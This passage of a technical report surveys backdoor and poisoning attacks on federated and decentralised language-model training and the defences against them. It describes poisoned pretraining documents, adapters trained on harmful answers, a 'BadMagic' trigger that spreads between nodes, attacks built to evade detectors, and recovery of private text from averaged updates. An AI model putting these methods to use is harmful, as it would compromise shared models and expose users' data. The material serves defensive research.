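Yao and colleagues did not test adapters, whose effect on a latent backdoor is harder to predict. The base model's weights stay unchanged, so local training can't erase anything in them. An adapter with parts in every layer can still change the features at every layer, which might disrupt the backdoor as full retraining did. But clean local data contain no examples of the trigger that would train the adapter to do this.

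### Base models poisoned through their text

An attacker who can't publish a base model may still be able to put text where a developer will collect it for training. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. This was true even though the larger models trained on more text, which made the poisoned documents a smaller share of their data.

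A fixed number of poisoned documents is much harder to find in a large collection than a fixed percentage. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 2.5% chance of including any. A record of where each document came from would be more useful than sampling, because an investigator could pull out everything from a suspect website. Someone who puts a downloaded model on phones usually has the weights but no such record.

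The figure of 250 poisoned documents can't be converted into a number of phones, because those documents were used in central training, where each one contributed directly to the model. In federated training, 250 poisoned messages on one phone produce a single update per round, and the server can limit its size. If the messages are spread over 250 phones, each affects the model only in rounds for which the server chooses that phone. The finding still matters for federated systems whose models are first trained on web text, as the Gboard models trained by Xu and colleagues were, because a backdoor could already be present before the first phone joins.

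### Adapters trained on harmful answers

Instruction tuning teaches a language model to follow requests by training it on pairs of instructions and answers. In federated instruction tuning, organisations do this with their own pairs and share only adapters. The usual kind comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a product of two much smaller matrices, called factors:

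W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

B has only r columns and A only r rows, and α sets the strength of the change. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 8, the two factors together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how easily the model shared by such a group can lose its safety training. They simulated ten clients with 500 examples each and ran 100 rounds of training, with three clients taking part in each round. Malicious clients trained on harmful conversations. A separate judge model scored the shared model's answers to dangerous requests, with higher scores meaning safer answers. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in one pairing of datasets, the score was 75.8 with no malicious clients, 20.8 when 20% of clients were malicious and 7.7 when half were. A general test of answer quality showed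 no decline, so an operator who ran only that test would have missed the damage.

Their defence, Safe-FedLLM, inspects the weights. Before federated training begins, the operator trains a simple classifier on adapter updates labelled harmless or harmful. The classifier examines the change in the B factors of the model's first layer, scaled to a standard length so that only the direction counts. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight in the average. The client-level version scores each client's final update. In the shadow version, each client also trains a second adapter that the server uses only for detection.

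These are the judge's scores with 30% malicious clients, for the same pairing of datasets (DnC is an earlier filter for outlying updates):

| Aggregation method | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 75.8 | 96.2 |
| Plain averaging | 14.8 | 44.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4 | 43.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6 | 59.0 |
| DnC | 16.9 | 67.1 |
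| Safe-FedLLM, client-level | 66.0 | 56.7 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow | 77.1 | 96.9 |

The shadow version restored safety on both models. In detection tests on Llama, it caught more than 99% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones. The client-level version did worse than two older methods on Qwen.

The classifier's training examples came from other parts of the same data collections as the simulated clients' data, so the results don't show whether it would recognise an unfamiliar kind of poison. The shadow version also depends on clients to train both adapters on the same data. A malicious client could train the shadow adapter on harmless conversations and upload a harmful main adapter, but the experiments didn't test this.

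Tao and colleagues acknowledge other limits. All clients must start from the same random values as the classifier's training examples, and a classifier built for one base model may work badly on another. The classifier's precision also fell in later rounds as the shared model changed. The shadow version avoided this problem but raised the graphics memory needed from about 21 to 41 gigabytes, which is feasible for a hospital or a bank but not for a phone.

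### Poison scattered among honest clients

Safe-FedLLM looks for malicious clients, but honest clients can also train on poisoned data. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies honest organisations that collect conversations from their users or buy data from outside suppliers. Some of those users or suppliers plant examples in which a trigger leads to an answer that ends with a malicious link, and the organisations unknowingly train on them.

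In the main tests, 25 clients fine-tuned a language model on question-answering data, and 10% of each client's examples were poisoned. On one dataset, with a trigger made of rare character strings, the attack success rate was 98.1% with plain averaging, 96.8% with Krum, 97.3% with the median and 97.1% with the trimmed mean. These rules aim for a result close to the average honest update, which here contains the backdoor. (They did much better in one case, where the trigger was a biblical writing style and the three rules cut the success rate from 99% to between 8% and 19%.)

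Since no client stands out, the defence has to examine individual examples, which only the clients can do. Before training starts, each client computes each example's gradient for one small part of the adapter. It then applies a cosine transform, which separates slowly varying patterns from quickly varying ones, and groups similar examples. A backdoor links many different questions to one answer, and Zhao and colleagues argue that this gives its gradients a recognisable pattern.

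A client can't tell which group is clean if most of its data are poisoned. Each client therefore sends the server the centre of its largest group. The server groups these centres, takes the middle of the largest group and sends it back. Each client then adds this point to its data, repeats the grouping and keeps only the examples in the same group as the point.

The method found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples in the main tests, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. It also discarded some clean data. In the combination where it found 92%, about a quarter of the discarded examples were clean, judging by the reported scores. When there was no poison, the method reduced accuracy by less than 1 point.

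The exchange with the server mattered most when poison was unevenly distributed. In one test, two attackers each poisoned 70% of the data at a different 30% of the clients. Clients found only 11% of the poison on their own, but 99% with the server's help. The two attackers' centres fell in different places, so the clean clients still formed the largest cluster. The defence fails if poison dominates at every client.

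Zhao and colleagues also tried to evade their own defence by linking one trigger to four different answers. This reduced the share of poison the defence found to 62%, but the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even with no defence. Because the disguise ruined the attack, the test leaves open whether an effective backdoor could escape detection.

Detecting poisoned examples on the client, where the data are, helps with provenance. If the client kept a record, it can look up which user or supplier provided the examples. The server could not do this because it receives only the centres of the groups.

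### A backdoor that spreads between neighbours

Some groups train without a server. Each participant, or node, sends its adapter to a few neighbours and averages the adapters it receives with its own. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., September 2026) showed how a single node can spread a backdoor to others in such a network.

The simulation had 16 nodes with three neighbours each and used base models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One node inserted the word "BadMagic" into 15% or 30% of its instructions, depending on the dataset, and replaced the answers to those instructions with a refusal. It also ignored the adapters it received, because they would have diluted the backdoor. After 24 rounds, its neighbours refused an average of 48% to 63% of requests containing the word, depending on the model and dataset, although none of them had trained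 on a poisoned example. In one combination of model and dataset, the backdoor had almost no visible effect for about ten rounds and then spread quickly, so an early test would have missed it.

Honest nodes pass on the backdoor when they share their own adapters, so a log of senders would be as misleading here as in the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues.

CHORUS, a defence by Biswas and colleagues, tests how a received adapter behaves. In the first test, the receiving node gives the adapter a prompt with worked examples, one of which pairs a random word, such as "Placid", with a refusal. It then asks a question containing the same word. Backdoored adapters copy the refusal much more often than clean ones, even though the random word isn't the attacker's trigger. All the nodes that received the adapter run this test with their own prompts, and they reject the adapter if a majority find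 that it refuses more than 25% of the time.

The second test looks for a memorised refusal. The node collects phrases that the adapter keeps producing, then measures how much an example of each phrase raises its probability:

movability = average log-probability per token with the example − the same without it

Seeing the phrase in an example makes a model much more likely to produce it, but has little effect if the model has already memorised it. For the attacker's refusal, the movability was about 1.07 for the receiving nodes' own adapters and −0.08 for the attacker's, a ratio of −0.07. CHORUS rejects an adapter if this ratio is below 0.1 for any phrase tested.

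In one combination of model and dataset, each test alone caught slightly more than 90% of the attacker's adapters. Together, the tests caught all of the attacker's adapters in all four combinations. The neighbours' refusal rate on requests with the trigger fell to at most 2.2%, about the same as a clean model's, and the nodes rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. The tests made each run take three to four times as long.

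These results cover only backdoors that cause refusals. The first test counts refusals, so it would not detect a backdoor that inserts insecure code or a false fact, and Biswas and colleagues did not try the second test on such backdoors. The vote also requires most of every node's neighbours to be honest. That is plausible among known organisations, but an attacker who can create fake nodes could surround a target with them.

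One attacker trained its adapter to pass the first test, using the nodes' own probe words. By round 15, all three neighbours scored the adapter below the 25% threshold, and only the second test detected it. No attacker in the experiments trained an adapter to pass both tests.

### Behaviour or weights?

Biswas and colleagues also tested a detector that Merenciano and colleagues published in 2026, which classifies adapters from the geometry of their weights, such as how concentrated the changes are in a few directions. They trained it with correct labels. It caught the attacker that ignored its neighbours, with no false alarms, but only because it had learned to recognise nodes that skip averaging rather than backdoors. When the attacker averaged in its neighbours' adapters as honest nodes do, the detector caught it in none of 22 cases, even though the attacker's own backdoor worked every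 time.

This result is compatible with the near-perfect scores of Safe-FedLLM's shadow version, which also examines weights, because the experiments differed. Tao and colleagues' malicious clients trained on harmful conversations, and the shadow adapter kept their updates separate from the shared model's changes. The attacker in the decentralised network had mostly ordinary data and a narrow trigger, and it mixed its adapter with honest ones. Examining weights may detect a client that trained on data very different from the other clients' data, but there is much less reason to expect it to detect a few hundred unusual examples.

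Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness, because they find only behaviour that someone thought to test for. CHORUS works without the trigger, but its designers knew the attack would produce refusals.

### Two ordinary factors can make a harmful product

A weight-based check can also fail if it measures A and B separately, because the model uses only their product. If each factor is a single number, for example, the pairs 10 and 0.1, 0.1 and 10, and 1 and 1 all change the model's weight by 1. A server that limits each factor to 3 would reject the first two pairs, which are harmless, and accept 3 and 3, which changes the weight by 9.

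With full matrices, direction matters as well as size. Each factor may look like those of honest clients, while their product changes the model in a way that no honest pair does. Because many different pairs of factors give the same product, Biswas and colleagues ran one of their comparison methods on the product.

Even checking every client's product may not be enough if the aggregator averages the two factors separately. Suppose one client sends B = 4 and A = 0, and another sends B = 0 and A = 4. Each client's product is 0, so neither adapter does anything. But the averages are B = 2 and A = 2, and their product changes the weight by 4. Two cooperating attackers could in principle split a harmful change this way. To catch it, the server would have to examine the product of the averaged factors before using it. It could do this even under secure aggregation, but it would not learn which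 clients were responsible.

### What a signed model file proves

A digital signature protects a model file after its release. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the check succeeds, the file has not changed since the holder of the secret key signed it. A phone can therefore reject a base model that someone altered on a download site, as long as the publisher's secret key is safe.

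The signature contains no information about how the weights were produced. In the latent-backdoor attack, the publisher is the attacker and can sign the infected model like any other model. An honest publisher whose web text included 250 poisoned documents would also produce a valid signature, as would an honest node that had absorbed a neighbour's backdoor. In the last case, the signature would identify the most recent party to train the adapter, but not the source of the fault.

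Local adaptation leaves another gap in what signatures cover. The same adapter has different effects on different base models, so a signature on the adapter alone doesn't establish what the combined model will do. The signer would need to include the base model's fingerprint. If the phone merges the adapter into the base weights, it creates a new file that the original publisher never signed.

A publisher can also sign a statement that lists the datasets, code and settings used to train a model. The signature makes it harder for the publisher to deny making the statement later, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true. To check it, someone would have to repeat the training from the same data or obtain a cryptographic proof that the training happened as described.

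## Experiments in recording training and tracing behaviour to a source

Checking how a model was trained requires records made during training. Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and it misreads a tissue slide. A record might show which settings each hospital used, and a tracing tool might find that one hospital's weights contributed most to the wrong answer. Neither would show whether someone there mislabelled slides, deliberately or by mistake, or whether the hospital's patients are unusual. Researchers have built separate tools for recording training, attributing outputs to clients and detecting attackers, and success at one of these tasks is only weak evidence of success at the others.

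### Recording on a small device

*ProvLight* (Rosendo, Mattoso and colleagues, 2023) describes a recorder for devices with little memory and battery power. A programmer adds calls to the training code, and each call records which task started or finished, when, and with what inputs and results. In federated training, a task might be one pass over the local data, with the learning rate as an input and the accuracy as a result. The resulting data follows a standard model, so it can be translated for other provenance systems.

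The main tests ran on boards with a 600 MHz processor and 256 MB of memory. The workloads were synthetic, with 100 tasks and up to 100 recorded values per task. Rosendo and colleagues compared ProvLight with two recorders designed for data centres:

| Cost of recording | ProvLight | DfAnalyzer | ProvLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time, tasks of 0.5 seconds | 1.5% | 40.5% | 57.3% |
| Extra time, tasks of 5 seconds | 0.3% | 4.3% | 6.0% |
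| Memory used | Under 4% | About twice as much | About twice as much |
| Extra power | 2.6% | 6.8% | 5.5% |

ProvLight is faster mainly because it compresses its messages and sends them over a lighter protocol, without making the training wait. On a very slow connection (25 kilobits per second), it added 1.6% to the running time of half-second tasks, while ProvLake added 321%. Total power differed little, averaging 1.43 watts with ProvLight and 1.49 with DfAnalyzer. With 64 devices recording at once, ProvLight still added less than 1.6% to the running time.

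Small devices can therefore keep records with acceptable overhead, at least for workloads like these. But the programmer chooses what to record, and a log of settings and accuracy doesn't show where the training examples came from. Someone who controls the device could also send false entries, and the experiments measured only the overhead of recording.

### TraceFL: which client contributed to a prediction

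Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, start from a single output of the shared model and look for the client most responsible for it. The method runs entirely on the server:

1. Run the model on the input and note the output of every neuron (a unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result).
2. Calculate how much the prediction would change if each neuron's output changed slightly. This is the neuron's influence.
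3. Divide each neuron's sum among the clients. The shared weights are an average of the clients' weights, so the sum splits into one part per client.
4. Multiply each part by the neuron's influence, count later layers more heavily, and add up the results for each client.

For one neuron, the contribution of client k is

c × pₖ × Σ(wₖ × z)

where c is the neuron's influence, pₖ the client's share of the training examples, wₖ its weights for that neuron, and z the inputs from the shared model's previous layer. Suppose three clients with equal amounts of data have weights of 1, 2 and 6 for a neuron with a single input of 2. The shared weight is 3 and the neuron's sum is 6, of which the clients contribute 0.67, 1.33 and 4. If the neuron's influence is 0.5, their contributions to the prediction are 0.33, 0.67 and 2. TraceFL converts the totals into scores that add up to 1, here 0.13, 0.18 and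 0.69, and names the third client.

Gill and colleagues tested four networks on six image or text datasets, two of them medical images. Most runs drew ten clients per round from a pool of 100 or more. For correct predictions, the method identified a responsible client 99% of the time, but they counted any client that held examples with the predicted label as responsible. If four of the ten clients hold that label, a random choice would be right 40% of the time. This criterion would be of little use for a keyboard's word predictions, because nearly every phone holds text containing a common word such as "soon".

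A second test deliberately changed one label to another throughout the data of one of ten clients, for example from cancer-associated tissue to fat. TraceFL identified that client 99.3% of the time, while an earlier tool, FedDebug, did so 32% of the time on the image tasks. Adding the kind of noise used for differential privacy did not noticeably reduce TraceFL's accuracy.

TraceFL always ranks some client first, even when no client was at fault, such as when the model failed because the slide was blurred. It also compares only the clients in the round that produced the model. Those clients all started from the previous shared model, so their weights already contain the effects of earlier clients' training. If an attacker planted a backdoor fifty rounds ago and has since left, TraceFL can only divide responsibility among clients whose models inherited it.

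### FLTracer: which updates look malicious

*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) aims to identify attackers during training, along with the time and type of the attack and the part of the model it changed. In each round, the server separately compares the signs of the numbers in clients' updates, how those numbers rank across clients, and the changes to different parts of the network. This helps it detect an attack that alters only a few layers.

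It also compares each client with its own past. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, predicts the client's next state from earlier ones. If a number that summarises a hospital's updates has been 10, 11 and 12 in successive rounds, the filter would predict about 13. A value of 14 would probably pass, while 40 would raise an alarm. A hospital with unusual patients can therefore differ from the others without looking suspicious, as long as its updates change slowly.

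FLTracer caught an average of 96.88% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 2.67% of honest ones in tests with heterogeneous data, six types of dataset and seven network designs. Zhang and colleagues accept that it will "sacrifice" honest clients whose data change abruptly, which could include a hospital that buys a new scanner.

The filter works only if clients return under the same identity, so it can be used with hospitals but not with anonymous phones. It may also miss an attacker that starts poisoning in its first round, because without earlier honest behaviour from that client, the filter can only compare it with other clients.

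### Trust scores across rounds

Zatsarenko, Chuprov and colleagues (2024), in *Trust-Based Anomaly Detection in Federated Edge Learning*, propose a simpler record for auditors. Before aggregation, the server groups the clients' models by similarity and finds the centre of the main group. It measures each model's distance from that centre and rescales the distances so that the nearest is 0 and the farthest is 1. A client's first reputation score, R, is 1 minus its distance, d. Later rounds update the score, with a heavy penalty for distances above a threshold. A second score, trust, rises and falls more sharply:

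trust = √(R² + s²) − √((1 − R)² + (1 − s)²), limited to between 0 and 1

where s is 1 − d. (The paper prints d in place of s, but that would give every client a trust of 0 in the first round, and the values it reports match the version above.)

The researchers, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, divided bank-transaction data among ten clients. They reversed the labels at client 2 and marked every transaction at client 3 as anomalous. These are some of the scores after the first round:

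| Client | Data | Distance | Reputation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Unaltered | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Unaltered | 0.289 | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| 4 | Unaltered | 0.444 | 0.555 | 0.156 |
| 10 | Unaltered | 0.461 | 0.536 | 0.109 |
| 3 | All marked anomalous | 0.866 | 0.133 | 0 |
| 2 | Labels reversed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The method ranks the two culprits last, but a server that excluded every client with trust below 0.2 would also lose clients 4 and 10. The rescaling adds to this problem because the farthest client always gets a distance of 1 and an initial reputation of 0, even if all ten clients are honest and nearly identical.

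An auditor can use the history of scores to see when a client began to differ from the majority, but would need other evidence to find out why. The scores are far less sensitive than the updates, because they reduce millions of numbers to one or two per round. An operator could keep them after deleting the updates.

### Attackers who know how the scoring works

These tests used crude label changes, but an attacker who expects to be scored can behave differently. The FLTracer study assumes an attacker who knows the detector's design, but its "adaptive" attacks were designed to get around earlier defences, so they are weak evidence about an attacker trying to defeat FLTracer itself.

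In *FLARE*, Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) tested a reputation system against an attack they call statistical mimicry. The attacker mixes its honest update with an artificial one and adds a small, steady drift that is hard to notice in any single round. FLARE scores clients on their performance, how unusual their updates are and how they behave over time. It tightens or relaxes its threshold as training proceeds. It gives suspicious clients less weight in the average and excludes only the least trusted, so an honest client with rare data can keep contributing.

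In tests with 100 clients, 5% to 30% of them malicious, FLARE improved robustness by up to 16% over other defences. The mimicry attack is a harder test than reversed labels, but Younesi and colleagues built it to evade traditional filters, so an attacker who knew FLARE's scoring rules might evade it more successfully.

A client can also manipulate attribution to its own advantage. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied scores that estimate how much each client's update improves the model, which a group of hospitals might use to divide payments. The attacker in their study generates artificial examples for labels that are rare in its own data, and adjusts them so that its update points in the direction the shared model has recently been moving. Its score rises and most honest clients' scores fall, while the model's accuracy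 stays about the same.

Gao and colleagues' result shows that attribution that is accurate among honest clients may not stay accurate once someone has a reason to distort it. Removing the lowest-scoring client could then exclude an honest hospital. They did not attack TraceFL, which calculates contributions differently.

### From a planted culprit to a live fleet

Most of these experiments plant a culprit and measure how often the tool finds it. A live system may have no culprit at all, or very few, and then even a low rate of false alarms produces mostly false accusations. If FLTracer's average rates held for every update, a million updates would produce these alarms:

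| Malicious share of updates | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 193,760 | 21,360 | 90% |
| 1% | 9,688 | 26,433 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 969 | 26,673 | 3.5% |
| 0.01% | 97 | 26,697 | 0.4% |

The last two rows use the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for data poisoning and model poisoning by phones. At those levels, an operator who treated every alarm as proof would almost always accuse an honest participant.

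False alarms also build up over time. If errors were independent, an honest hospital with a 2.67% chance of a false alarm in each round would have a 93% chance of at least one in 100 rounds. In practice, false alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the hospitals with the most unusual data.

The false alarm rate in a live fleet is hard to measure because the operator doesn't know which clients are honest. A group of hospitals could at least check the original slides and labels after each alarm.

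### Why tracing conflicts with secure aggregation

TraceFL needs each client's model from the latest round, and FLTracer and the Rochester scores need each client's updates over many rounds. Secure aggregation hides all of these and reveals only their sum, which cannot be traced to individual clients. An operator could apply TraceFL to the subtotals of smaller groups, but it would then identify a group rather than a single client. ProvLight can still run because it records what happens on the device, but its log may identify a device that the system was designed to keep anonymous.

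FLARE offers a partial compromise. Clients add noise to their updates before sending them, and the server scores the noisy versions. But the server still sees a separate update from each client, so clients' privacy depends on the noise, which also helps to hide attackers.

The risk an operator takes by keeping individual updates depends on the data and the model. The first section described Suliman and Leith's attack on keyboard text. *Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on updates from early in training, where previous methods struggled. *TIGER* (2026) covers a server that follows the protocol and only studies what it receives. A server that alters the model can extract much more, but clients who can inspect the model may notice.

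Images appear to be safer than text. Valadi, Hoseini and colleagues tried to reconstruct photographs from updates to modern image models in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025). In their main comparison of five designs at normal resolution, only one gave partly recognisable pictures. Four of the six researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software and so has an interest in this conclusion.

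In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The data protection authority concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct private information from the other's weights, and the project was not extended. Concern about leakage can therefore end a project even without a successful attack.

### Private sentences recovered from an average

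Deleting individual updates does not remove the risk completely. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (November 2026), Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues reported an attack that needs only the average of the updates. The attacker is an ordinary participant that follows the protocol and receives the shared model before and after a round.

In the first section's example, three clients sent updates of 2, 3 and 10, which moved a weight from 100 to 105. Client 1 sees that the average update was 5, so it can multiply by three and subtract its own 2 to work out that the other two sent 13 between them. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because its purpose is to deliver the correct sum.

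The attacker does the same for every weight and then reconstructs the text in four steps:

1. Find which tokens (words or parts of words) occurred in the other clients' text. In some models, only these tokens have non-zero entries in one part of the update.
2. Build candidate sentences from these tokens, using the update and the model's sense of fluent language to choose each next token.
3. Compute the update that each candidate would have caused, and keep the candidate if several of its tokens match the observed update by the same factor.
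4. Subtract the confirmed sentences' contributions and search the remainder again.

The last step roughly doubled the number of sentences recovered. In one test, four clients trained a model with 160 million weights on a total of 128 movie-review sentences. The first pass recovered 51 sentences word for word, and later passes recovered another 49. With the same settings, the attack recovered 123 of 128 sentences from company emails and 117 of 128 from medical text. The paper's headline figure is lower, at up to 80.2%, and covers rounds with up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension (the number of values it uses to represent each token). The main tests used models with up to 6 billion weights.

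The models most vulnerable to the attack have an internal layout called parallel-residual. On GPT-2, which lacks this layout, a reduced version of the attack recovered only 38 sentences across all tests, and a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. In a single run on a 7-billion-weight Mistral model, which also lacks the layout, the reduced version recovered 7 of 32 sentences. The attack also requires clients to train all the weights, so the results don't cover systems that share only adapters.

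Larger groups and longer texts also offer some protection. With 512 short sentences in a round, recovery fell to 41–43%, and it approached zero in the largest tests, which had up to 4,096 sentences. The 2019 Gboard run processed about 200,000 sentences per round. The paper's summary claims 100% precision, meaning that every accepted sentence was genuine, but precision fell to 80% for texts of up to 64 tokens and to 67% for texts of up to 96.

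Clipping had no effect on the attack, while random noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested. Shrikanth and colleagues did not try an attack designed for noisy updates, which might do better. Recovery also fell to zero when the server applied the average through an optimiser that rescales each weight's change, but they warn that this may not stop a modified attack.

The danger is therefore greatest when a few organisations fine-tune a suitable language model on small batches of text without noise. Tracing is also most practical in these systems. An archive of the shared model after every round would contain the same information as the averages, so in these systems it needs protection too.

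### Exclusion, rollback and unlearning

Once an operator has good evidence against a client, the simplest response is to exclude that client. This prevents it from poisoning the model further but doesn't repair the existing damage. In the FLTracer study's survey of earlier attacks, most backdoors took hold within about 30 rounds and lasted for more than 200. An operator who excludes the attacker and carries on training could therefore release a backdoored model. If the clients are anonymous phones, the operator may also have no lasting identifier with which to keep the attacker out.

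Rolling back means returning to a saved model from before the attack and retraining from there. It does not require individual updates, so it is compatible with secure aggregation. An operator who knows the trigger and has 3,000 saved versions can repeatedly halve the range to find the round in which the backdoor appeared, which takes about 12 tests. This assumes that the backdoor persisted after it appeared.

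The later the operator discovers the attack, the more training a rollback discards. The 2019 keyboard run took five days, so going back from round 3,000 to round 1,000 would discard more than three days of training, including every honest contribution made in that time. If the attacker is still among the clients, it can attack again after the rollback.

Federated unlearning is meant to remove one client's influence from a model while keeping that of the others. This is easy for a single round. If client 3's update of 10 is removed from the example above, the average of the other two is 2.5 and the weight becomes 102.5 instead of 105. But the honest clients started the next round from 105, and their updates would have been different had they started from 102.5. Subtracting the attacker's own updates therefore does not remove its influence on the honest clients' updates.

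The surest way to remove a client's influence is to retrain the model from the beginning without that client, which requires the full computation of training. FedEraser, which Liu, Ma and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses stored updates as a guide and has the remaining clients compute short corrections. They reported that it was about four times as fast as retraining.

Wu, Zhu and Mitra proposed another method in 2022. The server subtracts all the client's past updates, which damages the model, and then repairs it by training it to imitate the old model's outputs on clean, unlabelled data. These data don't contain the trigger, so the repaired model has little opportunity to relearn the backdoor. Wu and colleagues tested the removal on backdoors they had planted. An operator facing a real attack may not know the trigger, and then can't directly check that the backdoor is gone.

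Both methods need a history of individual updates. For the 2019 keyboard model, with 300 phones in each of 3,000 rounds, that history would take about 5 terabytes at four bytes per weight. It would also carry the privacy risks already described.

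## Cryptographic proofs of training and aggregation: prototypes and their costs

Most tracing tools require access to individual updates, and outsiders have to trust the tools' operator. Cryptographic proofs can ease both problems. A client can prove a fact about its update without revealing the update, and an aggregator can prove that it followed its own rules. Researchers have also built prototypes for the more ambitious task of proving that a model came from a particular training run on particular data. All of these proofs show only that a calculation was done correctly, so its input data could still be false.

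Most of these prototypes start with commitments. A common type, the Pedersen commitment, combines a value v with a random number r:

commitment = Gᵛ × Hʳ

Suppose the public numbers are G = 2 and H = 3, and each result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. Client 1 commits to an update of 2 with the random number 5, which gives 2² × 3⁵ = 972, or 6 after reduction. Client 2 commits to an update of 3 with the random number 4, which gives 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, or 4. The product of the two commitments is 24, which reduces to 1. A commitment to the sum of the updates, 5, with the sum of the random numbers, 9, is also 1. A server can therefore check a claimed total against the commitments without seeing the separate updates. With numbers this small, a cheat could easily find a second value that fits the same commitment, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows how to do this.

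### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) combined such commitments with secure aggregation, so that a server can enforce a norm bound on updates it cannot see. Each client commits to every number in its update, using its secure-aggregation masks as the random numbers. The server multiplies the clients' commitments together and removes the combined effect of the masks, which leaves G raised to the power of the total. The total is a fairly small whole number, so the server can find it by searching.

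Each client also has to prove that its hidden numbers are small. To prove that a number lies between 0 and 15, for example, a client can commit to four binary digits, prove that each is 0 or 1, and show that they make up the number. RoFL uses a proof system called Bulletproofs, which merges all of a client's range proofs into one. By the paper's formula, the merged proof for 262,000 eight-bit numbers takes up about 1.5 kilobytes.

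To show that an update's overall size is within a limit, the client commits to the square of each number and proves that the squares add up to less than the limit. However, a large update could pass this check if the sum wraps around. If numbers wrap around to 0 at 101, for example, an update of (10, 1) has squares of 100 and 1, which add up to 0. RoFL therefore also requires a range proof for each number, to rule out values large enough to wrap.

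The range proof is short, but the commitments and the proofs that they are well formed are large. For a model with 262,000 weights, each client uploads 51 megabytes if the rule limits each number in the update, or 75 megabytes if it limits the update's overall size, compared with about 1 megabyte for a plain update. Creating the proof took over two and a half minutes on a 16-processor cloud machine and eight to nine minutes on a two-processor one. The server took 19 to 20 seconds to check each client.

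These overheads grow in proportion to the number of weights. For the 2019 keyboard model, which has 1.4 million weights, one such server would take almost nine hours to check 300 phones, while a training round took 2.4 minutes on average. The operator would need more than 200 of these servers to keep up.

A server can avoid most of this work by checking a random sample of the weights. It chooses the sample after the clients have sent their commitments, so a malicious client can't tamper only with weights that won't be checked. If at least 0.5% of the numbers in a malicious update exceed the limit, about 3,700 checks reduce the chance of missing them all to one in 100 million, however large the model is. For 262,000 weights, sampling cut the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds and the server's from 19 to 3, but barely reduced the upload size.

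A client that broke the limit at a single weight would escape detection about 99% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack through so few weights would have to be extraordinarily sophisticated. In *ByzSFL*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) criticise another system for relying on sampling, arguing that small deviations in a few numbers could compromise the whole model. Sampling also doesn't work for a limit on overall size, because one unchecked number could make the sum of squares wrap around.

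In runs with 48 clients, training a 273,000-weight image classifier took about six times as long with sampled checks as with secure aggregation alone. Training an 818,000-weight text generator took only 1.3 times as long, because ordinary training already accounted for most of the time.

A valid proof shows only that the update's norm is within the bound. A client could make up an update within that bound without training, or train correctly on false labels. In RoFL's simulated attacks, a norm bound stopped a backdoor meant to make the model label green cars as birds, but bounds did much less against backdoors on inputs that few honest clients hold.

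### Finishing the round when clients misbehave

In RoFL, a client that sends a malformed message can also force the server to abandon the round and start again with other clients. If 1% of phones did this, about 95% of rounds with 300 phones would fail. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that removes such clients and still delivers the sum of the remaining updates.

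Each client encrypts its update with a secret key:

message = A × key + noise + Δ × update

A and Δ are public, and the noise prevents the server from solving for the key. Suppose A is 7 and Δ is 100, and three clients with updates of 2, 3 and 10 use keys of 11, 5 and 8 and noise of 1, −2 and 3. Their messages are 278, 333 and 1,059, which add up to 1,670, and their keys add up to 24. Subtracting 7 × 24 from 1,670 leaves 1,502, which rounds to 1,500. Dividing by 100 gives 15, the sum of the updates.

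The server therefore needs the sum of the keys, but no single key. In the real protocol, a key consists of 256 numbers even if the update has 16,000, so the clients have far less to share with one another. The protocol takes three rounds of messages:

1. Each client sends its encrypted update, with proofs that it encrypted the update correctly and that the update is within bounds. It also splits its key into shares, one for each member of a committee of 512 clients.
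2. The server discards clients whose proofs fail and forwards the other clients' shares. Committee members check these against the clients' commitments and report any that don't match.
3. The server verifies the complaints and announces a final list of clients. Each committee member adds up its shares from the clients on that list and returns a single total. From these totals, the server works out the sum of the keys.

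The final list is necessary because a malicious client could send a valid share to one committee member and an invalid one to another. If each member then added up only its valid shares, the totals would cover different groups of clients and could not be combined correctly. A complaint has to include evidence that the server can check, so a malicious committee member can't have an honest client removed. The server can correct for false totals from a few members.

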